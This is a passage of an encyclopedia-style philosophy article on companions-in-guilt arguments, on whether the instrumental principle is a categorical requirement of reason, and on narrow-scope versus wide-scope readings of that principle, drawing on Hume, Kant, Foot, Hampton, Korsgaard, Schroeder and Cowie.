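# Companions-in-guilt arguments from instrumental to categorical requirements of reason

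## The Humean view of reasons and the two kinds of requirement

A companions-in-guilt argument defends a suspect claim by showing that the objection to it would equally condemn a claim the objector accepts. Philosophers use such arguments above all to defend morality. One of them concerns categorical requirements, which apply to every agent whatever she wants. Moral requirements are the usual candidates. The objectors are Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. They hold that an agent's reasons for action depend on her desires, values or other contingent motives. (A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude.) If Humeans are right, someone who cares nothing for other people may have no reason to treat them decently. Yet most Humeans also accept the instrumental principle, which says that everyone ought either to take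 the means she believes necessary to her ends or to give up the ends. Critics of the Humean view reply that this principle is already a categorical requirement.

### Three attitudes that do not fit together

Suppose that Anna intends to catch the 6.15 train home. She believes that she will catch it only if she leaves her office now. And she does not intend to leave. Nobody is holding her back, and she has not changed her mind about going home; she simply stays at her desk. Each of these attitudes might be sensible taken alone, but together they conflict, and Anna has three ways out:

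- form the intention to leave now;
- give up the intention to catch the train;
- stop believing that she has to leave now.

She cannot change the belief at will. She may well drop it if the departures board shows a delay, but dropping it merely because it is inconvenient would replace one fault with another.

Small changes to the case would remove the conflict, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) show. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can coherently decline to fly if she thinks a ship would do as well. A dentist who believes that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain need not intend the pain, since she may expect to pull the tooth whether or not she intends the pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. So for the conflict to arise, Anna must believe that she will catch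 the train only if she now intends to leave.

Most philosophers who write on the subject agree that someone in Anna's position violates some requirement, but they agree much less about which requirement it is and whether she ought to comply with it. A coherence requirement requires an agent's attitudes to fit together, whether or not there is any reason for each of them. Suppose a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together well enough. That doesn't settle whether he has any reason to press it, and Humeans and their critics disagree about whether he does.

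### Hume and the Humeans

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and never opposes a passion, a word he used for both desires and emotions. He divided reasoning into two sorts. Demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, traces relations among ideas. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning from experience discovers causes and effects, but these discoveries would not move us if we were indifferent to the causes and effects themselves. In both cases, Hume held, the impulse comes from a passion and reason only directs it. Since only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, and reason alone cannot produce one, he concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

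Hume added a second argument, from the nature of passions. He thought that contradiction is a disagreement between an idea and the thing it represents. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot contradict truth or reason. My anger no more refers to some other object than my height does. In his most famous example, Hume held that he would not be going against reason if he would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He allowed that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not work. But he insisted that even then the fault lies in the judgment, not the passion.

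Oddly, Hume has no ground for calling Anna unreasonable. The train exists and she is right about how to catch it, so she has made neither of the mistakes on his list. The philosopher John Broome has a starker case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the open window is his only escape, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, yet most people would think him about as irrational as anyone could be.

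Modern Humeans usually want to be able to say so too. Millgram (1995) observed in *Was Hume a Humean?* that "Humean" has become a synonym for "instrumentalist" in discussions of practical reasoning. But instrumentalism may be a thesis about coherence or a thesis about reasons. As a thesis about coherence, it says that failing to take the means to one's ends is the only kind of practical incoherence. This is hard to believe, since it also seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one thinks one ought to do, or to intend two things that one believes cannot both happen. The thesis about reasons is the one that threatens morality. In its standard form, the desire-based theory, it says that an agent has reason to do just what would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. Humeans agree that her desires set the ends, but disagree about whether her beliefs or the actual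 facts settle what would satisfy them. For example, they disagree about whether an agent who wants a gin and tonic has reason to mix the drink when the bottle she believes contains gin actually contains petrol.

Two cases from Mason (2005), *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, show the appeal of the Humean view. A knitter who wants to finish a scarf quickly has a reason to choose a thick yarn, while one who is making a blanket for a friend's baby has a reason to choose fine cotton. Their reasons differ because their aims differ, and Humeans hold that all reasons for action depend on the agent's aims in this way. According to Harrison and Craig (1998), *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams held that the fact that justice requires something gives me no reason to do it unless I also happen to want to be just. Williams held a similar view about prudence, on which I have a reason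 to weigh the distant future equally with the near future only if I have a certain sort of prudential psychology.

Scholars dispute whether Hume himself accepted an instrumental norm. Christine Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. If reason concerns only truth and falsity, and passions and actions are neither true nor false, then there are no requirements of reason on action, not even the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Korsgaard points out that Hume nowhere recognises a person who makes no mistake and still declines to take those means. Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the more traditional, instrumentalist reading. On her account, a feeling of displeasure at cruelty leads me to believe that I ought to avoid being cruel. I then reason that talking about my success in front of my friend would be cruel, and conclude that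 I ought to keep quiet. This is practical reasoning from an end to a means. But Mason notes that if I boast anyway, Hume can, on this reading, call me less than virtuous but not irrational. So even Radcliffe's Hume does not clearly hold the norm that Anna seems to break.

In *Against All Reason?* (2010), Finlay holds that reasons depend on desires and denies that there is any instrumental norm, and he attributes both views to Hume. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Hume held this combination. The dispute matters beyond Hume scholarship because critics can use the instrumental principle against a Humean only if he accepts it, and if Finlay's reading is right, Hume did not. Their target is the modern Humean, who thinks both that reasons come from desires and that Anna is going wrong.

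### Kant's two imperatives

The vocabulary for the other side of the debate comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that all imperatives command either hypothetically or categorically. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for getting something else one wants, whereas a categorical imperative presents it as necessary in itself. "If you intend to go to law school, take the admission test" is hypothetical, and someone with no ends that the test would serve can ignore it. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is supposed to be categorical, applying even to someone who is indifferent to the swimmer. Requirements in general divide the same way, and a hypothetical requirement applies to an agent only because she has a certain end or desire.

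By "wants" Kant meant something closer to "intends" than to "would like". Someone who would merely like an expensive car is not irrational if she turns down a job that would pay for one. But turning it down can be irrational if she has made the car her end and believes she needs the job to get it. Kant claimed that whoever wills an end in this stronger sense also wills the indispensably necessary means that lie in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Later writers keep returning to this claim. Kant called it analytic, meaning true in virtue of the concepts involved, and thought it needed "no special discussion".

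If willing the end included willing the means, Anna's case would be impossible, because not intending to leave would show that she did not really intend to catch the train. A few philosophers accept that result. But Kant conceived of imperatives as commands to a will that can disobey them, and his qualification about the influence of reason leaves room for someone in whom that influence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests reading him as saying that if one wills the end, *rationality requires* one to will the means. Following Korsgaard, it also suggests that the means should be those the agent believes necessary, since it is not incoherent to fail to will a means one has never heard of.

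A particular hypothetical imperative stops applying to someone who gives up the end it serves. If Anna decides to spend the night in town, "leave now" no longer applies to her. The general principle behind the imperative may still apply, depending partly on whether it is a requirement on everyone or only on those who have an end, which readers of Kant dispute. Kant's brevity about hypothetical imperatives has tended to help the Humeans, who can accept from him that these imperatives are unproblematic and doubt only the categorical kind.

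### Foot on morality and etiquette

By the middle of the twentieth century, even philosophers who rejected most of Kant's ethics thought he had established that moral judgments are not hypothetical imperatives. Philippa Foot denied this in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), though she began by granting the evidence for it from ordinary speech. Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. We do not withdraw a moral "should" in this way. We still say that a man morally should not lie, even if he shows that honesty would serve none of his interests or desires.

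But many rules apply to people whether or not they care about them, and nobody thinks these rules especially important. Etiquette says that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this applies even to people who think the rule is nonsense. In Foot's other example, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary does not take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club, because the rule is enough to support the "should".

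If "categorical" just means "applies whatever the agent wants", etiquette is categorical. Kant's followers would never accept that, so Foot asked what more they mean by the word. She answered that people think one may reasonably ask why anyone should bother with etiquette. Considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force", whereas moral considerations supposedly give reasons to everyone. This is the distinction between a norm that merely applies to an agent and one that also has authority, the supposed power to settle what she ought to do. Foot complained that philosophers had asserted the authority of morality far more often than they had explained it.

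Foot argued that the amoral man is inconsistent only if he has accepted the rules he breaks, and he has not. He is guilty, she wrote, "of villainy but not of inconsistency". Nor need he be irrational, since a man acts irrationally only when he in some way defeats his own purposes, and wrongdoing may suit his purposes very well. When people say they have to do something, they usually mean that someone is forcing them, that they face a penalty, or that they have taken on a role, as a nurse has to make her rounds. None of these meanings explains the thought that one simply *has to* do what is right. Foot suspected that this special "must" is only a feeling left behind by strict moral teaching. A person can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards, and perhaps we feel bound by morality in much the same way.

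Foot did not think that this would ruin morality. People can care about the suffering of others for its own sake, and about liberty and justice, and she suggested that they might regard themselves as volunteers in those causes. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021), but the challenge does not depend on her continuing to accept it. However, Foot showed only that authority does not follow from application alone, so morality may still have authority on some other ground. Her account of irrationality also relies on a standard, that it is a fault to frustrate one's own ends. One can ask why Anna should care about that standard even if it applies to her, just as Foot asked about morality.

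### Companions in guilt

A companions-in-guilt argument defends morality by pairing it with something of high standing, whereas Foot paired it with something of low standing to lower its own. Lillehammer (2013) gives the general form in *Companions in Guilt Strategy*. Some claims, the A-claims, are under suspicion because they have a certain feature. Other claims, the B-claims, share this feature, but their credentials are much less controversial. If the feature does not discredit the B-claims, then, other things being equal, it does not discredit the A-claims either.

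Cowie and Rowland, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the strategy, give a deliberately simple example. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely and stubbornly about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the earth. The best estimates are about 4.5 billion years, young-earth creationists say about 6,000, and the dispute shows little sign of ending. Neither side concludes that the earth has no age. So widespread disagreement does not by itself show that there are no facts of the matter.

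A defence of this kind depends on two claims. The first is the parity premise, which Cowie and Rowland call the companionship claim. It holds that the suspect claim and its companion share the feature the objector objects to. In the example, an objector could reply that the evidence about rocks would settle the question for anyone who attended to it, whereas moral disagreement is not like that. The second claim is that giving up the companion would be unacceptable. An objector may dispute this too, since someone who is surer of the objection than of the companion can keep the objection and reject both the companion and the suspect claim. Even a successful argument of this form removes only one objection. It does not identify the faulty premise in that objection or show that the suspect claim is true.

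The phrase "companions in guilt" comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie held that people making moral judgments try to state facts of a kind that does not exist. Objective values would have to give people reasons independently of their desires, and he found the idea of such values too "queer" to accept. He advised believers in objective morality that their best move was "to look for companions in guilt". The form of argument is older than the phrase. Siegel, in *On Herbert J. Phillips, "Why Be Rational?"*, finds a 1940 version in which Phillips argued that if every judgment about what someone ought to do is false, then nobody ought to believe anything, including that claim. Mackie guarded against this sort of reply by denying only categorical imperatives, whose reasons do not depend on any present desire of the agent. His denial does not extend to hypothetical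 imperatives, or to the ordinary thought that Anna should either get up or forget about the train.

His restriction depends on the distinction between the two kinds of imperative. Lillehammer distinguishes arguments by analogy, such as the one about the age of the earth, from arguments by entailment, in which the disputed claims follow from the accepted ones. He counts Korsgaard's work as an argument by entailment, since she argues that hypothetical imperatives are valid only if categorical ones are. Entailments are hard to establish, and only some of the disputed claims may follow from the accepted ones. Even if a Humean had to concede one requirement independent of desire, it would not follow that there is a requirement to help the drowning swimmer.

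## The argument from the instrumental principle, premise by premise

The case for making the Humean concede that one requirement, and then for turning the concession against her, takes five steps:

1. The instrumental principle binds every agent, whatever her ends are.
2. It does not bind her because she wants to follow it, or because of any other particular desire.
3. A requirement that binds every agent whatever she wants is categorical, so the instrumental principle is categorical.
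4. The Humean's objection to moral requirements is that they are categorical.
5. So either the objection fails or it condemns the instrumental principle as well.

Most Humeans would rather keep the instrumental principle, and critics expect them to give up the objection. According to *Against All Reason?*, Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard have all argued in this way. The fifth step follows from the others, so a Humean who wants to resist the argument has to find fault with one of the first four.

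### Whom the principle binds, and why

In an influential 1973 article on Kant, Thomas Hill argued that a single Hypothetical Imperative, in effect the instrumental principle, underlies all particular hypothetical imperatives and applies to every rational agent. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, agrees that the general principle holds for all rational beings and concludes that it "is not hypothetical". Anna can escape the requirement to leave now by giving up her goal of catching the train, but the general principle applies to her whatever she wants.

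Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, finds this universal reach hard to understand because laws have jurisdictions. Suppose that New York forbids drivers to turn right at a red light. A New York driver who waits complies with the law. A driver in Cairo who turns right on red neither complies with it nor violates it, because the New York legislature has no power over him. A New Yorker who drives out of the state escapes the law, which is not the same as complying with it. If the instrumental principle binds everyone, then something must have jurisdiction over every rational agent, and Schroeder finds that puzzling. He suggests instead that each agent has jurisdiction over herself. Anna's commitment to leaving in time comes from her own intention to catch the train, not from a general rule, and she releases herself from it by dropping the intention.

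The critic may not lose much if Schroeder is right. Intending an end would still commit every agent to the means, whatever she wants. Admittedly, this sort of universality is easy to come by. A driver in Cairo ought to wait at red lights if he is ever in New York, but New York's traffic laws don't bind him now. The critic needs Anna's commitments to bind her whether or not she cares about keeping them, and Schroeder does not trace their force to any desire to keep them. He even allows that, if this is Kant's view, an agent may need a transcendental argument (one from what we cannot help presupposing) to establish that she has authority over herself at all. So the critic can restate the first step in Schroeder's terms and continue the argument.

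The argument for the second step is that a desire seems to be the wrong kind of thing to give the principle its force. Suppose the principle bound Anna only because she wanted to be efficient. If she lacked that desire, she could sit at her desk, intending to catch the 6.15 and knowing that she had to leave, without making any mistake. Yet she seems to be making exactly the mistake she would make if she did want to be efficient. James Dreier, who is sympathetic to the Humeans, adds that she would already need the principle to act on a desire to follow it.

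Desires still matter, because what the principle requires of Anna on a given evening depends entirely on her ends. Finlay relies on this to derive each requirement to take some means from the desire for the end, without a general principle. But a Humean who thinks that the second Anna is breaking a general requirement cannot point to a desire as the source of that requirement.

### Hampton's version

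Jean Hampton aimed the argument at people who think of themselves as scientifically minded. In *Rational Choice and the Law* (1992), she described rational choice theorists, who treat rationality as the maximising of expected utility, as "unabashed Humeans". On their view, reason does not govern our basic ends. It can assess an end only if we pursue it as a means to something more basic, since only then is there causal reasoning to check. The legal theorist Jules Coleman, whose book Hampton was discussing, was slightly less purely Humean. He accepted that reason directs us to some ends, giving as his example the claim that people ought to maximise utility. As Hampton remarked, rational choice theorists always make that claim, so they too must account for an "ought".

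Hampton attacked the instrumental view in a series of articles and then at length in *The Authority of Reason* (1998), which she had nearly finished when she died in 1996. The suspect feature in her version is objective authority, which a reason has if it binds an agent without operating through her contingent desires and preferences. Her opponent is the naturalist, who finds no place for such authority in a scientific account of the world and whose case she sets out in the chapter *Instrumental Reasons*. If reason could dictate our ends, we would need some special "sight" to detect what it dictated, and scientists have found no such capacity in human beings. There would also have to be ends that we were rationally compelled to pursue though nothing in us moved us towards them. Scientific accounts include no objects or properties with prescriptive power of their own, which is why Mackie called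 them queer. The naturalist therefore falls back on instrumental reason, believing that it involves none of these things.

Hampton held that instrumental reason involves objective authority just as morality does. Anna can learn from her knowledge of causes that she will miss the train unless she leaves now, but not that she ought either to leave or to give up on catching it. If that "ought" holds for her however she feels about taking means to her ends, it has the same authority that the naturalist found too strange to believe in. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, Hampton wrote that hypothetical imperatives have "the same mysterious objectivity" as the categorical one. She held that their force depends on the force of a prior categorical imperative that partly defines instrumental rationality. She also thought Kant was wrong to find hypothetical imperatives easier to explain.

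Schroeder agrees with Hampton that a universal instrumental imperative would be as puzzling as a moral one, but he takes this as a reason to doubt that any universal instrumental imperative exists. The more conditions a requirement has, the more we can appeal to in explaining why it holds. Anna's intention to catch the train helps to explain why she has to leave now. If a requirement holds unconditionally, we can appeal only to the fact that she is a rational agent. Two philosophers can therefore accept the parity premise and draw opposite conclusions from it.

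A determined naturalist might also say that the authority of "ought" is only a product of our culture, to be explained by psychologists and sociologists. Hampton associated this view with Allan Gibbard and admitted that it was the only account that suits naturalism, although it makes our ordinary judgments about practical reason mistaken. She answered it in the chapter *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science*. Naturalists think that we ought to believe scientists rather than astrologers or mystics. If scientists' authority is also only a product of our culture, we have no special reason to accept an argument from science. If it is more than that, scientific method already has objective authority, and any argument from science against such authority refutes itself.

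The naturalist can answer this by saying that scientific methods lead to true beliefs far more often than astrology does. That is a fact about reliability, not an "ought", and it gives anyone who wants true beliefs a motive to listen to scientists. To block this reply, Hampton would have to show that people ought to follow the evidence even when they have no interest in the truth, which this naturalist will deny.

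### Instrumental reasoning and deduction

*Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998), a reply to Hampton in the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*, compares taking the means to one's ends with drawing conclusions from one's beliefs. If I believe that every evening train stops at the junction, and that the 6.15 is an evening train, then I ought not to deny that the 6.15 stops at the junction. Few naturalists are troubled by that "ought", and according to the reply, the normativity of instrumental reasoning is no more problematic. Hampton had also claimed that only something non-natural could explain how instrumental norms move people to act. The reply answers that a wholly naturalistic story can explain why people tend to draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and that a similar story can explain why they tend to take the means to their ends.

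On the face of it, though, this comparison just adds another companion in guilt. The deductive norm applies to people whether or not they want to be consistent, so it looks categorical as well. A critic can agree that deductive and instrumental norms have the same status, and then reply that a naturalist who rejects every "ought" that does not depend on desire must give up the norms of logic too. The comparison helps the naturalist only if deductive and instrumental norms share a feature that makes them unproblematic for naturalism and that moral norms lack.

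One candidate is that there are plain facts on both sides. True premises in a valid argument guarantee a true conclusion, and it is also a fact that Anna will miss her train unless she leaves. But neither fact is an "ought". Someone can see that a conclusion follows from her beliefs and still wonder whether to accept it or drop one of the beliefs. Hampton's question was about the norm requiring her to do one or the other.

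A better candidate is that deductive norms and the instrumental principle both concern only how attitudes fit together. Deductive norms supply no premises and the instrumental principle supplies no ends, whereas a moral requirement to help a drowning swimmer applies even to people who have no end that helping would serve. This difference is real, and it answers much of the naturalist's worry, since nobody needs a special "sight" for ends to notice that she is ignoring the means to an end she already has. But the naturalist still has to explain where the prescriptive power of these norms comes from, because a requirement to be coherent is still an "ought".

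### Three senses of "categorical"

Hill agreed that the instrumental principle holds for every rational agent and that its support includes no premises about what people want. He still called it hypothetical, because he counted an imperative as hypothetical if it yields no specific prescriptions until we know a person's ends. Korsgaard calls it categorical in effect, because all rational beings have to obey it. They disagree more about the word "categorical" than about the principle. The word has at least three senses in this debate. A requirement may be categorical because it applies to people whatever they want, because its authority does not derive from their desires, or because it demands a particular end or act. The table below compares three requirements on these points.

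| Requirement | Applies whatever one wants | Has authority not derived from desire | Demands a particular end or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a third-person invitation in the third person | Yes | No, according to Foot | Yes |
| Take the means to your ends or give up the ends | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Help a drowning swimmer | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

If "categorical" means only that a requirement applies whatever one wants, the parity premise is true but does not help the critic. The rules of etiquette, Foot's example, are also categorical in this sense, and no Humean objects to morality for being categorical in this way.

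The Humean doubts that moral requirements have authority. With respect to authority, the parity premise holds if the instrumental principle has it, which is a substantial condition. Anna violates some standard of coherence, but a guest who answers an invitation in the wrong grammatical person violates a standard too. A Humean could consistently say that neither of them has any reason to care, but would then have to give up the thought that Anna ought either to leave or to forget about the train. A Humean who keeps that thought accepts at least one requirement with authority over people who have no desire to comply with it, and needs some other objection to morality.

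The instrumental principle demands no particular end or act, so someone who objects only to requirements that do can consistently accept it. Korsgaard replies that the most general form of Kant's categorical imperative names no particular act either. It tells us to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone, which gives us a way to identify moral laws, much as the instrumental principle gives us a way to get from ends to means. Korsgaard thinks both come from the nature of willing, which she takes to be a way of causing things. Means are the causes available to an agent, so an agent who wills an end must take the means. Causes also operate according to laws, so the agent must act on some law. At this level, Korsgaard says, the two imperatives "really are on a footing".

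Even if she is right about that, the two principles differ in the specific requirements they yield. Kant's general imperative is supposed to yield requirements that hold for people whatever their ends are, such as the requirement to make only promises that one intends to keep. The instrumental principle yields nothing specific until somebody supplies an end. So the parity premise fails in this third sense, and the Humean can rely on that difference. But the Humean then has to explain what is wrong with demanding particular ends. It is no longer enough to object that such demands would need authority independent of desire, because the Humean has accepted that the instrumental principle has that authority.

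### Removing an objection and proving a requirement

Suppose the Humean does not retreat and the critic wins on authority. Then a requirement can bind people independently of their desires, and this feature alone does not discredit moral requirements. This removes one objection to them, but it does not establish the positive conclusion that there are further categorical requirements and that some of them are moral. According to *Against All Reason?*, opponents of desire-based views hold that once we grant one norm independent of desire, there seems to be no principled reason not to allow others. But allowing that there could be others does not show that there are any.

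According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, it is now more common, in the literature that grew out of John Broome's work on rational requirements, to accept both instrumental and non-instrumental requirements. But a non-instrumental requirement need not support morality. A standard example is the requirement to intend to do what we believe we ought to do, which someone who believes she owes other people nothing can satisfy while letting the swimmer drown. Korsgaard argues for the positive conclusion differently. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she claims that there can be no requirement to take means unless there are also principles that direct us to ends.

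### Cowie's dilemma

Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, thinks that such arguments cannot establish even the defensive conclusion. He discusses moral error theory, the kind of view, like Mackie's, on which all moral judgments are false. The companions he considers are epistemic facts, which concern what we have reason to believe given our evidence. These look categorical too, since evidence that a train has left is a reason to believe it has left even for someone who would rather not know. Cowie grants that there are epistemic facts and that they share every feature error theorists object to in moral facts. He still thinks the argument fails, and that it would fail with any other companion.

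Cowie asks whether the argument that persuades us the companion is genuine has a parallel for morality. If it does not, we have a reason to accept the companion that we lack for morality, so the two are not on a par. If it does, the parallel argument already establishes that there are moral facts, and the comparison with the companion is unnecessary. For example, someone who denies that there are any reasons for belief has to admit that there is no reason to believe her denial. Cowie doubts that this proves her wrong. Even if it does, the argument supports reasons for belief but not moral reasons, because someone who denies that there are any *moral* reasons can still have plenty of reasons to believe what she says.

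Cowie compares this with a debate about numbers. Some philosophers who distrust abstract objects follow W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam in accepting numbers because our best scientific theories cannot do without them. These philosophers still treat being abstract as a reason to doubt that something exists, so they do not accept every proposed abstract object. Cowie argues that, similarly, being categorical may still be a reason to doubt a supposed fact, even if the case for a few categorical facts is strong enough to outweigh that doubt.

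The instrumental principle seems to fit this pattern. Probably the best argument for it is that planning could hardly go on without it. Someone who saw nothing wrong with adopting ends and ignoring the means to them would not really be planning, but people can plan without caring about drowning swimmers. So the stronger the critic's case for the principle, the more special the principle looks. Still, Cowie's objection leaves the Humean with a weaker premise. She began by saying that no requirement has authority independent of desire. Now she has to say that requirements with such authority are suspect unless they have some special support, and she has to explain why they remain suspect when she accepts one herself.

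Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, makes this point about reasons for belief. Cosker-Rowland claims that moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation, in which a fact counts in favour of something, whether an action or a belief. The word "reason" does not seem to be ambiguous between them in the way that "bank" is between rivers and money. We can say that a swimmer's plight is a reason both to believe that she needs help and to help her. If there is only one relation here, someone who already accepts reasons for belief adds more instances of it by accepting moral reasons, but no new kind of thing. A preference for fewer things of the same kind is a weak consideration at best, and Cosker-Rowland thinks that the drawback of declaring so much of our moral talk and practice mistaken easily outweighs it.

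In an example meant to support the claim, a traveller returns from a remote island and finds that his small daughter can answer every question about it, including how many people live there and what their favourite dish is. He somehow knows that there is no explanation of how she does it. He should still doubt fortune-tellers and faith healers, but it would be odd if the strangeness of the connection alone still made him doubt that she will get the next question about the island right. As for numbers, Cosker-Rowland replies that followers of Quine and Putnam refuse to admit further abstract objects because they believe that only what science needs exists, whereas nobody believes that the only things that exist are those we cannot deny without defeating ourselves.

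This answers half of Cowie's dilemma. The ordinary conviction that cruelty is wrong may be too weak to establish that there are moral reasons while a serious metaphysical objection stands against them, but strong enough once the objection is removed, in which case the companion is not redundant. But even if instrumental and moral reasons would involve the same relation, it does not follow that the relation holds in both cases. Some people owe others money, but this does not show that I owe you any. Cosker-Rowland draws only the defensive conclusion that the categorical nature of moral reasons does not warrant doubting them.

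It is also unclear whether the reply can help with the instrumental principle. The reply works for reasons for belief because they are reasons. But if the instrumental principle is only a coherence requirement, Anna may have no reason to leave, and the critic would then have no instance of Cosker-Rowland's relation to start from. Accepting the principle might make further coherence requirements seem less strange, but it would not make a reason to help the swimmer any less strange.

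A later article by Cowie, *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), objects to using reasons for belief as the companion. Suppose that a departures board shows a train leaving at 8.25. An error theorist can agree that this makes it more probable that the train leaves then, but deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason to believe so. To rule this out, her opponent has to say that such reasons simply *are* relations of evidential support. But error theorists never found these relations between evidence and hypotheses mysterious. If reasons for belief are nothing more than that, they are no longer good companions for moral reasons.

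The same problem arises for the instrumental principle. A Humean can agree that Anna intends to catch the train and that leaving now is the only way to catch it. If her being required to leave or give up the train is nothing over and above these facts, the Humean can accept the requirement without accepting anything much like what moralists believe in. If it is something more, the Humean may deny that it exists. *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist* replies to the epistemic version of this argument that error theorists cannot treat only moral reasons as irreducibly normative, because their arguments for doing so apply to reasons for belief as well. A critic of the Humeans could similarly argue that we can know all the descriptive facts about Anna's intention and the timetable and still ask whether she ought to do anything about them.

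None of this will trouble someone who never believed in categorical norms of any sort. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes the same about the epistemic argument. The instrumental principle may be the better companion in this respect, because giving it up makes more difference. An error theorist who gives up categorical reasons for belief can keep her evidence and her interest in the truth, so little changes for her, but a Humean who gives up the instrumental principle can no longer say that Anna ought to do anything about the 6.15.

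## What the instrumental principle demands, and whether it gives reasons

If Anna intends to catch a train, a Humean who keeps the instrumental principle might think that she ought to leave for it, or only that she ought not to stay at her desk while still intending to catch it. The first requirement applies to Anna because of an end she has, and doesn't apply to people who lack that end, whereas the requirement to avoid a clash between one's attitudes applies to everyone.

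### Narrow scope and wide scope

Let E stand for "Anna intends to catch the 6.15", B for "Anna believes that she will catch it only if she now intends to leave", and M for "Anna intends to leave now". The arrow means "if ... then", and O(...) means that Anna ought to make true whatever is in the brackets. The two readings of the principle differ in where the "ought" goes:

- **Narrow scope:** (E and B) → O(M). If Anna has the end and the belief, then she ought to intend to leave.
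- **Wide scope:** O((E and B) → M). Anna ought to be such that, if she has the end and the belief, she intends to leave.

E and B are both true of Anna. On the narrow reading, it follows that she ought to intend to leave, and philosophers call drawing this conclusion "detaching" it. On the wide reading, she ought only to avoid having the end and the belief without the intention to leave, so the conclusion doesn't follow. She can comply by forming the intention, giving up on catching the train or changing her mind about when she has to go. Similarly, suppose I ought not to wear brown shoes with my black suit, and I have already put on the brown shoes. It doesn't follow that I ought to leave the suit in the wardrobe, since I can still change my shoes.

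Schroeder (2005) points out in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that the readings also differ about who is under a requirement. Suppose Anna decides to spend the night in town after all. On the narrow reading, the requirement no longer applies to her, just as New York's traffic laws do not apply to a driver in Cairo. On the wide reading, it still applies, and she complies with it.

### The would-be murderer

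Schroeder's example against the narrow reading is a man who intends to be an axe-murderer. On that reading, he ought to sharpen his axe, stake out victims, and eventually swing the axe at someone. The bootstrapping problem is that merely by intending an end, however wicked or foolish, an agent could make it true that he ought to do whatever it takes to achieve it. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, describes a similar worry, that our intentions would automatically give us reasons, however we came to have those intentions.

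Beliefs raise the same problem. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, imagine Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If these beliefs gave him a reason to believe whatever follows from them, he would have a reason to believe that he can fly. Broome adds that every proposition follows from itself, so on this view any belief could make itself reasonable.

Humeans have their own grounds for rejecting the narrow reading, at least if "ought" means what someone ought to do all things considered. The murderer may not trouble them, because on the desire-based theory he does have reason to sharpen the axe if killing is what he most wants. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to smoke and believes that he must light up to do so. The narrow reading implies that he ought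 to intend to light up, which is false on the desire-based theory because smoking would frustrate his strongest desire.

On the wide reading, neither man has to go through with his plan. The murderer ought either to take the means or to stop intending murder, and he can do the latter. Stephen Darwall made a related move in *Impartial Reason* (1983) against an argument for the Humean view, an argument that Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one, so Jo is irrational. If this sort of irrationality is always a failure to respond to reasons, then Jo has a strong reason to use the cleaver, which comes from Jo's own end. It then seems that reasons in general depend on the agent's ends. Darwall replied that Jo's attitudes may conflict even if Jo has no reason to use the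 cleaver. This reply blocks the Humean's argument, but a Humean can turn it against the critic, since it implies that irrationality need not involve failing to respond to a reason.

Jonathan Way's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that keep the narrow reading but weaken the "ought". Schroeder uses a subjective "ought", the sense in which someone who reasonably mistakes the liquid in her glass for gin ought to take a sip. Finlay uses an instrumental "ought", so that "he ought to sharpen his axe" means roughly that he will not achieve his end unless he does. That claim is unobjectionable, but it does not advise the murderer to sharpen his axe.

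Another option is that one ought to take the necessary means only to ends one *ought* to pursue. The murderer then has no obligation to prepare. But Way points out that this principle does not cover everyone who seems to make Anna's mistake. A man who starts an affair against his better judgment still seems irrational if he ignores the means to it. So does someone who could equally well have gone to the mountains, decides on the beach, and then does nothing to get there.

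### Whether the wide reading really avoids the problem

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power, believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and can change neither attitude. He can then satisfy the wide requirement only by intending to kill his rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* takes this case from Kieran Setiya and Patricia Greenspan and combines it with the principle that we ought to take any necessary means to what we ought to do. It follows that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival after all.

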